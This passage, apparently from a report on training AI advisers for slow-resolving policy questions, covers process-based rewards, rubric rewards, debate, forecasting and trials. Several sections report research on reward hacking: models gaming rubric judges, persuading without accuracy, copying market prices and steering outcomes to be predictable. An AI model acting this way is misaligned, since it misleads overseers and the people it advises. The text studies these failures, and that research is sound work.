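The ministry also loses less than a software company would by banning real results from the approval, since the ministry has no adult results to use. The overseer can take as long as needed during training. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on results, could supply the forecasts. They warn that a market might correctly predict a high score that the system would get by cheating.

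They also prove that MONA does at least as well as an expert if the approval equals the exact expected value of taking the action and then following the expert's policy. Nobody knows that value for a preschool programme. Heath replaced the exact approval with one that a model had learned from examples. The best run showed no cheating, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for exact approval. Heath's pilot trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the system had hardly learned the task and had little chance to learn to cheat at it.

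Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, because they expect that for now developers can detect and fix most cheating.

### Rubrics as rewards

Researchers now often judge an AI agent's steps, though mostly for a different reason. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) survey 1,547 papers on AI agents and find that a single pass-or-fail result becomes less informative as tasks involve more steps. Researchers have responded by scoring the steps. Most of the tasks still produce something checkable, such as repaired software, within hours rather than decades. Chen and colleagues warn that if developers train and test agents on similar assumptions about what progress looks like, the training and test scores can be wrong in the same way.

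For questions without a checkable answer, developers increasingly use a *rubric*, a written list of criteria, with a language model as the judge. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics for open-ended questions, and others that penalise faulty reasoning in mathematics even when the final answer is right. For each question, the usual reward is

Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

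where cⱼ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets criterion j and 0 if not, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. One criterion for preschool advice might be "states what the comparison children did instead".

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, then used the criteria to train a model with 7 billion parameters. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the best rubric method scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training on a judge's overall mark out of ten. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam, it scored 7% higher. The exam result is better evidence because the exam has known answers, whereas HealthBench measures much the same thing that the training rewarded.

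Most of these rubrics came from reference answers that an expert or a stronger model had written. In a separate test, Gunjal and colleagues left the references out.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall mark, no reference answer | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall mark, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
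| Model-written rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics helped even without a reference answer, which is encouraging for policy advice, where nobody has a correct answer. But physicians knew what a good reply looked like and could base the test on that.

### When the judge's score rises and the answers get worse

The best evidence against rubric rewards also comes from medicine. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models using scores from either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B), and had three leading models check those scores. Every 25 training steps, they measured the share of newly credited criteria that all three checkers rejected. In medicine, that share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge, so by the end most of the apparent progress was grading error. With the stronger judge,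 it stayed between 15% and 21%.

The judges often gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, or for a claim the answer never made. A vague match to the topic could also earn credit. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), answers could win high marks by claiming to be correct. To prevent this, the judge was required to quote supporting text for each content criterion it credited. After 600 steps of one training run in the same study, all eight attempts got full marks on 41.2% of the questions. When every attempt scores the same, R − b is zero, and the model learns nothing more from the rubric.

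Using a stronger judge fixed only part of the problem. Strong judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's when they marked with the rubric, but not when they marked without it, when they preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant, and the rubrics mostly rewarded the presence of information.

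*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces a similar failure to adding up marks. Training raised a small model's coverage of HealthBench's criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as making an emergency referral clear, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

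Suppose a rubric for grading advice on a preschool programme has ten equally weighted criteria, and the most important is whether the adviser compares the programme with what children would otherwise do. An answer that meets this criterion and five others scores 0.6. A longer answer that fails it but meets eight easy ones scores 0.8, so training favours the longer answer.

The study's remedy is to group related criteria and give marks for a group only when an answer meets every criterion in it and avoids stated disqualifying faults, such as delaying urgent care. Compared with ordinary rubric training, this raised the physicians' score to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0, but the physicians' score was still far below the untrained model's.

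Models rather than clinicians did all this marking. The reversal also depended on the subject. Two judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model in creative and practical writing. They also preferred it in dialogue, though one only narrowly. Readers can see most of what matters in a piece of writing. Policy advice is probably closer to medicine, where one wrong decision can outweigh a lot of useful detail.

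The researchers also found a way to detect the problem before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Paraphrasing changed it by about one point. The ministry could run the same check within a day by removing the crucial caveat from good advice and seeing whether the judge's score drops.

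Other repairs work during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the gap between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes its method as dropping a random subset of the criteria at every step so that the model never optimises the same rubric twice. Mahmoud and colleagues found a stopping signal that needs no second judge. They compared the probabilities the model assigns to certain answers with and without the rubric in its prompt. The difference shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric without being shown it, and it stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's scores peaked. This signal shows when a model has stopped getting better at following the rubric, but not whether the rubric is right.

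### Learning to persuade

When a judge cannot verify a claim, a more convincing argument scores as well as a better one. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the true quality plus biases plus noise, much as an official's rating was V + m. The biases include favouring long answers, flattery and answers that assert their own quality.

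Human judges can be misled too. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval, then gave people a few minutes to judge the models' answers to questions about long passages. Training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate, and the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points.

According to *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, Christiano would address this danger by training the system to answer questions about its reasons in as much detail as anyone wants. Overseers would thoroughly audit a random sample of answers and punish any justification that seems subversive. Suppose a misleading argument gains 0.2 in reward, overseers audit 1% of answers, and an audit has a 50% chance of exposing the deception. The penalty must exceed 0.2/(0.01 × 0.5) = 40 for honesty to earn more reward on average. No penalty is large enough if auditors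 have no chance of finding the deception.

### Debate and model-written critiques

Several methods use AI to make the judge harder to fool. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Training rewards the winner, so each system gains by exposing the other's errors. They hoped that false claims would be harder to defend than to refute, and that the judge would need to follow only the disputed points. In Christiano's *iterated amplification*, the overseer judges the next version of a system with help from several copies of the current one.

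In a debate over preschool advice, one debater might cite the benefits that Perry participants showed as adults. The other could answer that the Perry children had few alternatives, while a third of the comparison children in the Tennessee study attended another programme. A busy official might never have found this difference alone, but can understand it immediately when a debater points it out.

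In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate on questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60% to 88% and model judges' accuracy from 48% to 76%. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks the same year. Debate consistently beat advice from a single system that might have been arguing for the wrong answer. Debate also beat having the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text the judge lacked, but otherwise the results of that comparison were mixed.

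Critiques are simpler, because one model lists possible flaws in an answer and the judge decides which are real. OpenAI researchers found in 2022 that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. A later OpenAI model, CriticGPT, caught more bugs in code than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. A programmer can check a reported bug by running the code, but an official has to read a preschool trial to find out that an objection to it was invented.

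### Advice nobody can follow

Christiano illustrates the main drawback of this approach with a particle accelerator. An AI proposes a design and defends it with an argument about physics that nobody can follow. People can either approve the design and see whether it works, or refuse it and permanently give up much of what AI could do for them.

Farquhar and colleagues make the same point with Go. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A system trained on their approval would probably never have learned it. But a game of Go ends within hours and the rules determine who has won, so it is easy to let a program try moves that nobody understands.

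The ministry cannot quickly learn which incomprehensible advice to trust. Suppose such advice raises earnings by 3% when it is right and lowers them by 9% when it is wrong. Following it raises earnings on average only if it is right more than 75% of the time, since 0.75 × 3 = 0.25 × 9. In Go, anyone could estimate how often the advice is right after a few hundred games, but for preschool the first result would take 31 years to arrive.

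Refusal is therefore the better default for a national programme that would be hard to reverse, even though it will sometimes mean turning down excellent advice. The case for refusal is weaker where people are already doing badly and have little to lose. Before giving up on an argument, it is also worth asking the adviser to break it into smaller steps, because a statistician may be persuaded by a fifty-page version of an argument that a minister could not follow in one page.

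### Questions with no known answer

Each of these experiments had an answer key, such as hidden tests, physicians' agreed criteria or the text of a story, which the researchers withheld from the judge and used to check the judge's decisions. No such key exists for the effect of a new kind of preschool on earnings in 2057. Debaters can quote every existing trial and still disagree about whether the results will carry over, because no passage in those trials settles the question.

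Process-based training can still remove mistakes that a competent judge would recognise, including omitted trials, bad arithmetic and forecasts that are far too confident. Much poor advice probably contains at least one of these mistakes. But the training cannot supply knowledge that neither the judge nor the assistants have.

The ministry could test its judges by showing them arguments for programmes from the 1960s to the 1990s, with only the evidence available then, and checking whether they prefer the arguments for programmes that worked. But there are only a handful of such programmes, and both expert and model judges may already know how they turned out.

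## Training on questions that resolve soon

The proposal is to train a model on questions that resolve soon and rely on its skill carrying over to questions that resolve slowly. For example, a developer can ask whether parents will fill 90% of the preschool places by October and check the answer within months. The developer can train the model on thousands of such questions, scoring every reply exactly, and then use it for slower questions, such as how preschool affects earnings at age 35.

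### Ngo and Christiano on what carries over

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, defended this idea in a written exchange with Christiano about *What failure looks like*. He expects developers to use trial and error mainly on tasks with quick feedback, because slow real-world tasks provide so little. A system that has learned to reason well and understands the world would then apply that reasoning to the slow tasks. Ngo sees little reason why it would strongly favour easily measured goals there. People who enter an unfamiliar field and get verbal instructions soon learn its subtler concepts, and can pursue goals based on them too.

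Christiano agrees that skill may carry over to longer horizons, perhaps from 100 days to 10,000. But he worries that a model that learned to do well on measurable goals over 100 days may pursue closely related goals over 10,000. He finds it "completely unclear" that generalising to longer horizons implies generalising from measurable goals to unmeasurable ones.

Suppose a developer trains an adviser on small school policies, and officials score each policy a month later on test results and complaints. The adviser could earn high scores by trying to help the children or by trying to look good at the next check. If both aims lead to the same advice in every training case, the scores cannot show which aim the adviser has. Either aim can also guide plans that span 31 years. An adviser with the second aim might plan skilfully for good tax records in 2057 and ignore whether the people in those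 records are lonely.

Ngo answered that long tasks differ too much from short ones for a narrow goal to carry over unchanged. For example, reducing reported crime over ten minutes has almost nothing in common with reducing it over ten years. He expects a system to learn to follow instructions in general, because training can include a huge variety of them, and this habit would not favour measurable goals. Christiano replied that the same training could also teach a system to do what the person giving the instruction would rate highly. A system that followed instructions without regard to its ratings would probably score worse.

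They also disagreed about how much it would help to check systems after deployment. Ngo pointed out that people can judge a system already in use with measurements that take far too much time and effort to use in training, including years of study by whole academic disciplines. A system that never trained on those measurements has had no chance to learn to game them. Christiano expected developers to look for training methods that do well on those measurements too, and he thought it realistic to collect 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans. He saw one-week and one-year ratings as the same kind of thing, and both as different from what people really want.

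Ngo ended the exchange more sympathetic to the argument than he began it. Neither he nor Christiano had an experiment to settle the question, but Christiano put the chance of good generalisation somewhere between 25% and 75% if people really try for it.

Ngo's kind of transfer could overcome delay, but not the lack of a definition. A model that predicts children's test scores at age six might also learn to predict their earnings at 35, which tax offices will record. Christiano's objection still applies to predicting how good each life was, because no office will record that. Ngo allowed that prediction may be a special case, since it is a natural concept that transfers easily between settings. Forecasting is therefore the most favourable test of the proposal, and developers have now tried forecasting at scale.

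### How to score a forecast

The *Brier score* measures a forecast's error as (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gives an event and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. An adviser that gives an 80% chance that parents will fill the preschool places scores 0.04 if they do and 0.64 if they do not.

If the event's true chance is q, the average score is

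q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² is zero when the forecaster reports the true chance, so honest reporting gives the lowest, and therefore best, average score. The term q(1 − q) reflects uncertainty in the event itself, which no forecast can remove. For an event with a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average, 50% scores 0.25, and 100% scores 0.30.

If the reward is instead 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model that answers "yes" to the same question with probability p earns 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) on average. This is highest when p is 1, so training pushes the model to answer "yes" every time. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) gives this as the reason to expect overconfident models from ordinary right-or-wrong rewards.

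Developers of forecasting models often use the negative of the Brier score as the reward. In *FutureWorld* (2026), a model searched the web, forecast open questions and received its reward once the answers were known. If it failed to give a valid probability, it received −1, the lowest possible reward. Its accuracy on a fixed set of 500 questions generally improved over eight consecutive days of training. Other projects train on questions that have already resolved, which is faster. *AlphaBet* (2026) adds up a model's rewards across several forecast dates, so the model has to keep its estimates accurate as news comes in.

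The choice of scoring rule seems to matter less than having a sensible one. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared models trained on different rules, using 965 questions kept out of training. Every trained version had a lower (better) Brier score than the original model. The version trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, and a version trained on a logarithmic score had the best logarithmic score.

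One answer shows very little about a forecaster. Suppose each event has a 70% chance of happening, and one model gives it 70% while another gives it 60%. The first model's average score is better by only 0.01, but on any single question it scores either 0.07 better or 0.13 worse. Telling the two apart takes about 660 independent questions, by the formula used to size the earnings trials. A developer can collect that many questions about the coming month, but nobody has results at age 35 from 660 preschool programmes.

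### Models against human forecasters in 2026

*Forecasting Future World Events* (2022) found that language models performed far below human experts. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into parts, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. On 5 September, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others took second and fifth place, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

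Metaculus also compares a team of the best bots with a team of its professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's score in each season, where zero means a draw.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
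| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer difference is far too small to rule out chance (p = 0.935). Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, disputes the claim of parity. ForecastBench's human forecasts date from 2024, and the superforecasters made them largely alone, although teams do better. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its comparison with those forecasts becomes less reliable over time. The Metaculus results are stronger evidence on this point because the professionals took part in each season.

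Good Judgment also suspects that some systems copy market prices. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse on these questions than the price they received. None, including the superforecasters' median, did clearly better after allowing for the number of tests. Copying a good price is a reasonable way to forecast an election, but no market exists for questions such as how preschool will affect earnings in 2057.

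Together, the results suggest that the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people on questions that resolve within a few months.

### From four months to thirty-one years

The Metaculus Cup has a horizon of four months, and the ministry's is 93 times as long. Systems reach ForecastBench's main leaderboard 50 days after submission. Good Judgment points out in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the questions resolved so far are mostly those with the shortest horizons.

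AI systems readily answer questions that take years to resolve. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked one for the chance that a project would halve the rate of colds by 2040. After five minutes of research, it answered 7% and gave sensible reasons, such as that more than 200 viruses cause colds. The answer may be excellent, but people can only check the system's record on questions that resolve in four months.

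Some habits that score well over four months fail over decades. *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, describes AI agents that stuck to historical patterns that no longer applied. These are selected failures, so they don't show how common the habit is, but training on short-term questions might encourage it. Suppose a law has a 2% chance of being repealed in any four-month period. A prediction that it will still be in force is right 98% of the time over four months, but only about 15% of the time over 31 years (0.98⁹³ ≈ 0.15).

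A model that has learned the rate of repeal, and not just to predict no change, can do this calculation itself. But small errors in the rate compound over decades. If the chance of repeal is 1% every four months, the law has a 39% chance of lasting 31 years, and if it is 3%, the law has a 6% chance. On four-month questions, an error of one percentage point worsens the Brier score by an average of only 0.0001, and detecting it takes about 6,100 questions. Even with an accurate rate, the calculation assumes that the rate stays the same for three decades, which no four-month question can test.

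### The human record at long range

Skilled forecasters can predict somewhat further ahead than others. According to the Hindustan Times, research from 2015 found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. Evidence about forecasts beyond a few years is limited. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* reviews past attempts to forecast ten or more years ahead. In most of them, the forecasts could not be compared with a simple baseline, so it is hard to tell whether the questions were difficult. The forecasters' incentives to be accurate were usually weak or unclear.

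In 2023, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues published an unusually good test of long-range forecasting. In 1988 and 1997, specialists and generalists had given probabilities for events over the next 5, 10 and up to 25 years. The questions were about two things that change slowly, which countries have nuclear weapons and where national borders lie. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy fell as forecasts looked further ahead, and it fell faster on topics where expertise had given no advantage at shorter range.

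The ministry can use this result to decide which long forecasts to distrust first. If people who know a topic well cannot forecast it better than others five years ahead, their knowledge is unlikely to help 25 years ahead. However, the study's questions suited forecasters because "no change" was usually a safe answer, since most countries do not acquire nuclear weapons and most borders do not move. There is no equally safe default when forecasting the effect of a new kind of preschool. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* calls the study a "lone bright spot" and adds that it covers only human forecasters.

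A second check, over a shorter period, comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity, some as far off as 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Their short-term accuracy therefore gives no reason to prefer either group's estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100, which was 6% for the median expert and 1% for the median superforecaster.

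People and AI systems have also repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, top forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems that year. One such miss would prove little, but the misses have gone in the same direction for years. This matters for predicting the effects of preschool because earnings in 2057 will depend on how AI changes the labour market.

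### Catching bad forecasts before they resolve

Developers can expose some bad forecasts before the final result is known. The simplest way is to have the adviser forecast *intermediate milestones* on the way to that result, such as attendance at five, test scores at six and graduation at 18. Suppose the adviser gives an 80% chance that attendance will rise, a rival gives 40%, and attendance does rise. The odds that the first adviser has the better account of the programme then double, because 0.8/0.4 = 2.

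Milestones can show that an adviser misunderstands the early years, but not that it is wrong about what happens after the last milestone. A forecaster could have predicted the early gains in Tennessee perfectly and still missed the losses at age 12. A score based on milestones is a surrogate for the long-term outcome, so it depends on the same assumptions as any other surrogate.

*Consistency checks* compare an adviser's forecasts with each other. An event cannot be less likely to happen by 2035 than by 2030. Suppose an adviser gives a 40% chance that parliament will pass a law by 2030 and a 30% chance that it will do so by 2035. Replacing both numbers with 35% would improve the total of the two Brier scores whatever happens.

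| When the law passes | Total score for 40% and 30% | Total score for 35% and 35% |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.850 | 0.845 |
| Between 2030 and 2035 | 0.650 | 0.545 |
| Not by 2035 | 0.250 | 0.245 |

The adviser has therefore made a mistake that anyone can prove today. Its forecasts should also be consistent over time. If it says 30% now but expects to say 50% next year, it already has a reason to say 50%.

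Consistency checks work at any horizon because they don't require known outcomes, but a consistent adviser can still be wrong. For the same event, forecasts of 1% by 2030 and 2% by 2035 pass the check, and so do forecasts of 90% and 95%. In 2024, Daniel Paleka and colleagues found that language models with more consistent forecasts also tended to have better Brier scores once the questions resolved. Training on consistency could weaken that link, since a model can make its forecasts agree without learning anything about the world.

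Developers can also score a forecaster on how well it predicts other forecasters' answers. In 2021, Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting the median forecast of a separate skilled group. If each person expects the others to aim for the truth, an honest estimate is a good guess at theirs. On questions with known answers, reciprocal scoring worked about as well as scoring people on the real results.

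Reciprocal scoring exposes careless and eccentric forecasts, but it cannot detect an error that everyone shares. If the true chance is 60% and the group's median is 20%, a forecaster who says 60% gets a penalty of 0.16, and one who copies the group gets none. This problem is worse with AI systems, because models trained on much the same text are likely to make the same mistakes. A model that could reproduce market prices as closely as GPT-4.5 did would score extremely well.

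The fourth method is to test a model on past events that happened after its training data ends. If the data end in January, the model can be asked to forecast events from February onwards, even though the developer already knows the outcomes. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) replays past events, letting agents search a stored collection of documents while withholding the outcomes and market prices. Its test set contains 230 events. A developer can also change a model's instructions and run the same questions again, which is impossible with people because they remember the answers.

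This is the only one of the four methods that measures accuracy against real results on the question asked. It fails if the answers leak to the model. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that resolved questions may appear in a model's training data. A search can also return a page edited after the event. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites such leaks as its reason for doubting several claims that models beat superforecasters. The survey recommends also testing models on questions that had not resolved during training.

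The method can only cover the time between the end of a model's training data and today, which is usually months for a new model. A 31-year test would need a capable model trained only on data from before about 1995. Prompting a modern model to answer as if it were 1995 doesn't remove the later information from its training. Researchers have trained models only on old text, but these have been far smaller than modern ones, so a poor result might reflect the model's size and not the difficulty of the question. The same recessions and pandemic also affected events throughout those 31 years, so a thousand questions about the period provide far less evidence than a thousand independent ones.

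### What replay makes possible in a game

Strategy games also have long delays between decisions and their results, but researchers can replay them. In Freeciv, an open-source game, each player builds a civilisation over many turns by founding cities, developing technologies and fighting or negotiating with rivals. The screen shows a running score. In *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, Liu, Che and colleagues (2026) studied how often that score is misleading.

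They compared pairs of positions from recorded games. In 26% of the pairs, the position with the higher score led to the worse result. In seven other games, the share ranged from 8% in backgammon to 68% in Othello. In Freeciv, the share fell from 55% in the first tenth of the game to 8% in the last tenth. A player who spends heavily on new cities, for example, may fall behind at first but still win.

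The researchers valued each position by saving the game there, having the built-in computer players finish it eight times, and averaging the final scores. They then trained a small language model as a judge, using 10,800 pairs of positions and the replay results. When the position with the higher current score was actually the worse one, the judge picked the better position 77.5% of the time. Five leading AI models did so only 26% to 34% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Warning them that the score could mislead raised their accuracy to only 32% to 38%.

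Liu and colleagues trained two otherwise identical judges, one on replay results and the other on the preferences of a leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the misleading pairs, the judge trained on replay results was right 61% of the time and the one trained on preferences 39%, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's own 33%. A judge trained on expert opinion can learn the experts' mistakes, and developers run the same risk when they train an adviser on experts' approval of its reasoning.

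The researchers then used the judge to reward a model for playing well. They trained the model on the last 20 turns of the game, followed by the last 40, the last 80 and finally all 120.

| Reward used in training | Gain when training on the last 80 turns | Gain when training on all 120 turns | Final score in full games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result at the end of the game | 5.04 | 2.87 | 23.21 |
| Running score | 0.83 | 4.87 | 23.29 |
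| Judge | 8.94 | 2.77 | 21.30 |
| Running score early, judge later | not tested | 5.21 | 22.37 |
| End result early, judge later | not tested | 5.15 | 23.35 |

The judge helped most in the middle of the game, when the running score is often misleading. Over full games its advantage disappeared. The best mixed reward scored only 0.14 points more than rewarding the final result alone, and using the judge alone did worst. Although the judge had learned from replays, its estimates in turns 10 to 29, with around 100 turns to go, had almost no correlation with the final score (about 0.1), compared with about 0.35 for the running score.

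This result is encouraging for the ministry because it shows that a model can learn not to be misled by an early measure. But the model learned this by comparing eight endings from each saved position, all played out under the game's real rules, whereas the simulated results that Liang and colleagues showed to raters came from a model's guesses. Officials cannot rerun a country's history from the same starting point, so they cannot tell how much of a good result was luck.

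The rules also change over the decades it takes for advice to succeed or fail. When Liu and colleagues tested their judge under a different set of Freeciv rules, its accuracy on misleading pairs fell from 77.5% to 59.2%. That change in rules is probably small compared with three decades of new technology, school reform and changes in tax law.

### Predicting an event and knowing what would cause it

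Even a perfect forecast of what children will earn at 35 would not show how much of those earnings would be due to preschool, which is what the minister wants to know. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, suggests that the real challenge may be working out how to use forecasts rather than making them accurate.

Suppose half of all districts are rich and half are poor. Children from rich districts go on to earn $50,000 on average and children from poor ones $40,000, and preschool doesn't change either figure. If 80% of rich districts and 20% of poor ones fund preschool, children from districts with preschool will earn an average of $48,000 and the others $42,000. A forecaster who says "if a district funds preschool, its children will earn $48,000 on average" is right, but a minister would be wrong to conclude from the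 gap that preschool adds $6,000.

Astral Codex Ten calls the first kind of statement a *conditional* forecast and the second a *causal* one. Training on resolved questions teaches a model to make conditional forecasts. A question that begins "if this district funds preschool" resolves only in districts that do fund it. Most of those districts are rich, so the reward is highest for an answer that includes the effect of their wealth.

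An AI forecaster can narrow the gap by considering more conditions. If it forecasts rich and poor districts separately, the $6,000 disappears. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel but manageable for a machine. At least one company tries something like this, though no study has shown how well it works. The method also depends on knowing which conditions to include. Leaving out family support makes preschool look better than it is, while holding attendance fixed hides any benefit preschool has through raising attendance.

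AI systems may also be worse at conditional questions than their general record suggests. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute's experts told Astral Codex Ten that they still expected AI to trail the best human forecasters on conditional questions, and a new benchmark is under way. The institute tests causal forecasts in the strategy game Freeciv, where researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and see what follows.

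Rewarding an adviser for accurately forecasting the results of its own recommendations could make its advice worse. Suppose it gives a 95% chance that children's earnings will stay the same without a programme, and a 60% chance that home visits will raise them. The best average Brier score it can expect, where lower is better, is 0.0475 if the ministry does nothing and 0.24 if the ministry funds the visits. An adviser optimising for its score would recommend doing nothing, because that result is easier to predict. Training on past events avoids this problem because the model cannot change them, but an adviser in use can influence what it is forecasting.

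Randomised trials make better training questions, because a model that learns to predict the results of new trials is learning to predict programmes' effects. Developers could collect hundreds of trials that report within a year or two. But a model trained on them would learn about short-term effects, and its forecasts for age 35 would again depend on that skill carrying over to long-term ones.

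## Running trials on the people who are advised

An adviser can forecast events well without making the people who consult it better off, since they may ignore good advice, carry it out badly or follow bad advice. Researchers can test whether an adviser helps people by running a randomised trial in which access to it is the treatment.

A careers service that advises thousands of school-leavers a year could run a trial by choosing at random which of them talk to an AI adviser. The education ministry cannot do this for its own decision, because it has no second ministry to compare itself with.

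### Designing a trial of an adviser

The service has to compare everyone it offered the adviser to, including people who never opened it, with everyone it didn't. This comparison, called an *intention-to-treat* analysis, keeps the groups as alike as the lottery made them. Comparing people who followed the advice with people who didn't would be misleading, because those who followed it may be more determined people who would have done better anyway.

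The service also has to choose what the comparison group gets, and this determines what the trial measures.

| Comparison group gets | What the difference between the groups measures |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or a place on a waiting list | The advice, plus the effects of attention and of expecting help |
| A conversation with the same chatbot about something else | The effect of discussing the problem, apart from the effect of chatting |
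| A printed guide | What the adviser adds to information people could get anyway |
| A human adviser | Whether the AI could replace the person |

Before any results arrive, the researchers should write down which outcomes and subgroups they will examine. If they test 20 unrelated outcomes at the 5% level and the adviser affects none of them, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" effect (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64).

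The follow-up has to last long enough for people to act on the advice and for their actions to have an effect. A trial that measured earnings after one year would undervalue advice to train as a nurse, much as early measurements of earnings undervalued Job Corps.

### The AI Security Institute's trial

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. In July 2025 the researchers recruited 2,302 people who were broadly representative of UK adults. Each person chose a topic (health, careers or relationships), answered questions about it, and then talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes in one of nine randomly assigned conditions.

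In eight conditions, people discussed a personal problem with the chatbot. These conditions covered every combination of three yes-or-no choices about the model's instructions: whether they stressed safety, whether they asked for concrete steps, and whether they included the person's details and answers. In the ninth condition, the comparison group, people talked to the chatbot about a hobby or interest. The researchers asked everyone about their well-being before the conversation, straight after it and two to three weeks later. About 95% completed the follow-up.

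At the follow-up, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group, who had received tips about hobbies. People were about as likely to follow advice with serious consequences as advice with minor ones. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice. Including personal details in the instructions raised the share who said they had followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

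The advice had no lasting effect on well-being relative to the hobby conversations. Immediately after discussing a problem, people scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group on a scale that combined ten questionnaires. By the follow-up they scored 0.02 lower, with a 95% interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. Between 6% and 8% of people in each condition developed symptoms of depression or anxiety above a clinical threshold, with no reliable difference between conditions.

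Among people who had discussed a problem, those who said they had followed the advice improved by 0.11 more than those who said they had not. This difference does not show that the advice worked, because the same gap was 0.17 in the hobby group, which served as the comparison. Perhaps acting on almost any suggestion does people good, or perhaps people who report following advice also tend to report feeling better.

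### What three weeks can show

Luettgau and colleagues assigned participants to nine conditions with equal probability, so the hobby group had only about 256 people. As a result, the standard error was about 1.5 times as large for the comparison between advice and hobbies as for the comparisons among types of advice. A trial meant mainly to test whether advice helps should put closer to half of its participants in the comparison group.

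The trial also had no group that didn't use a chatbot. Well-being returned roughly to its starting level in both groups, but the trial cannot show what would have happened without a chatbot.

Nobody checked whether people had followed the advice, and some may have said they had to please the researchers. Such exaggeration would affect both groups, so the 16-point difference between them is more trustworthy than the 75.6% figure.

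A single conversation also differs from ordinary use, in which people return for months and the chatbot may remember what they said. Repeated use could add to the benefits or make people dependent, but the trial measured neither. The model was a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, 14 months old at the time. A second model checked every reply and replaced those it flagged as harmful, a safeguard that ordinary users may not have. The reviewers judged only 0.09% of the original replies potentially harmful, but that rate comes from single, brief conversations with people who mostly had everyday problems.

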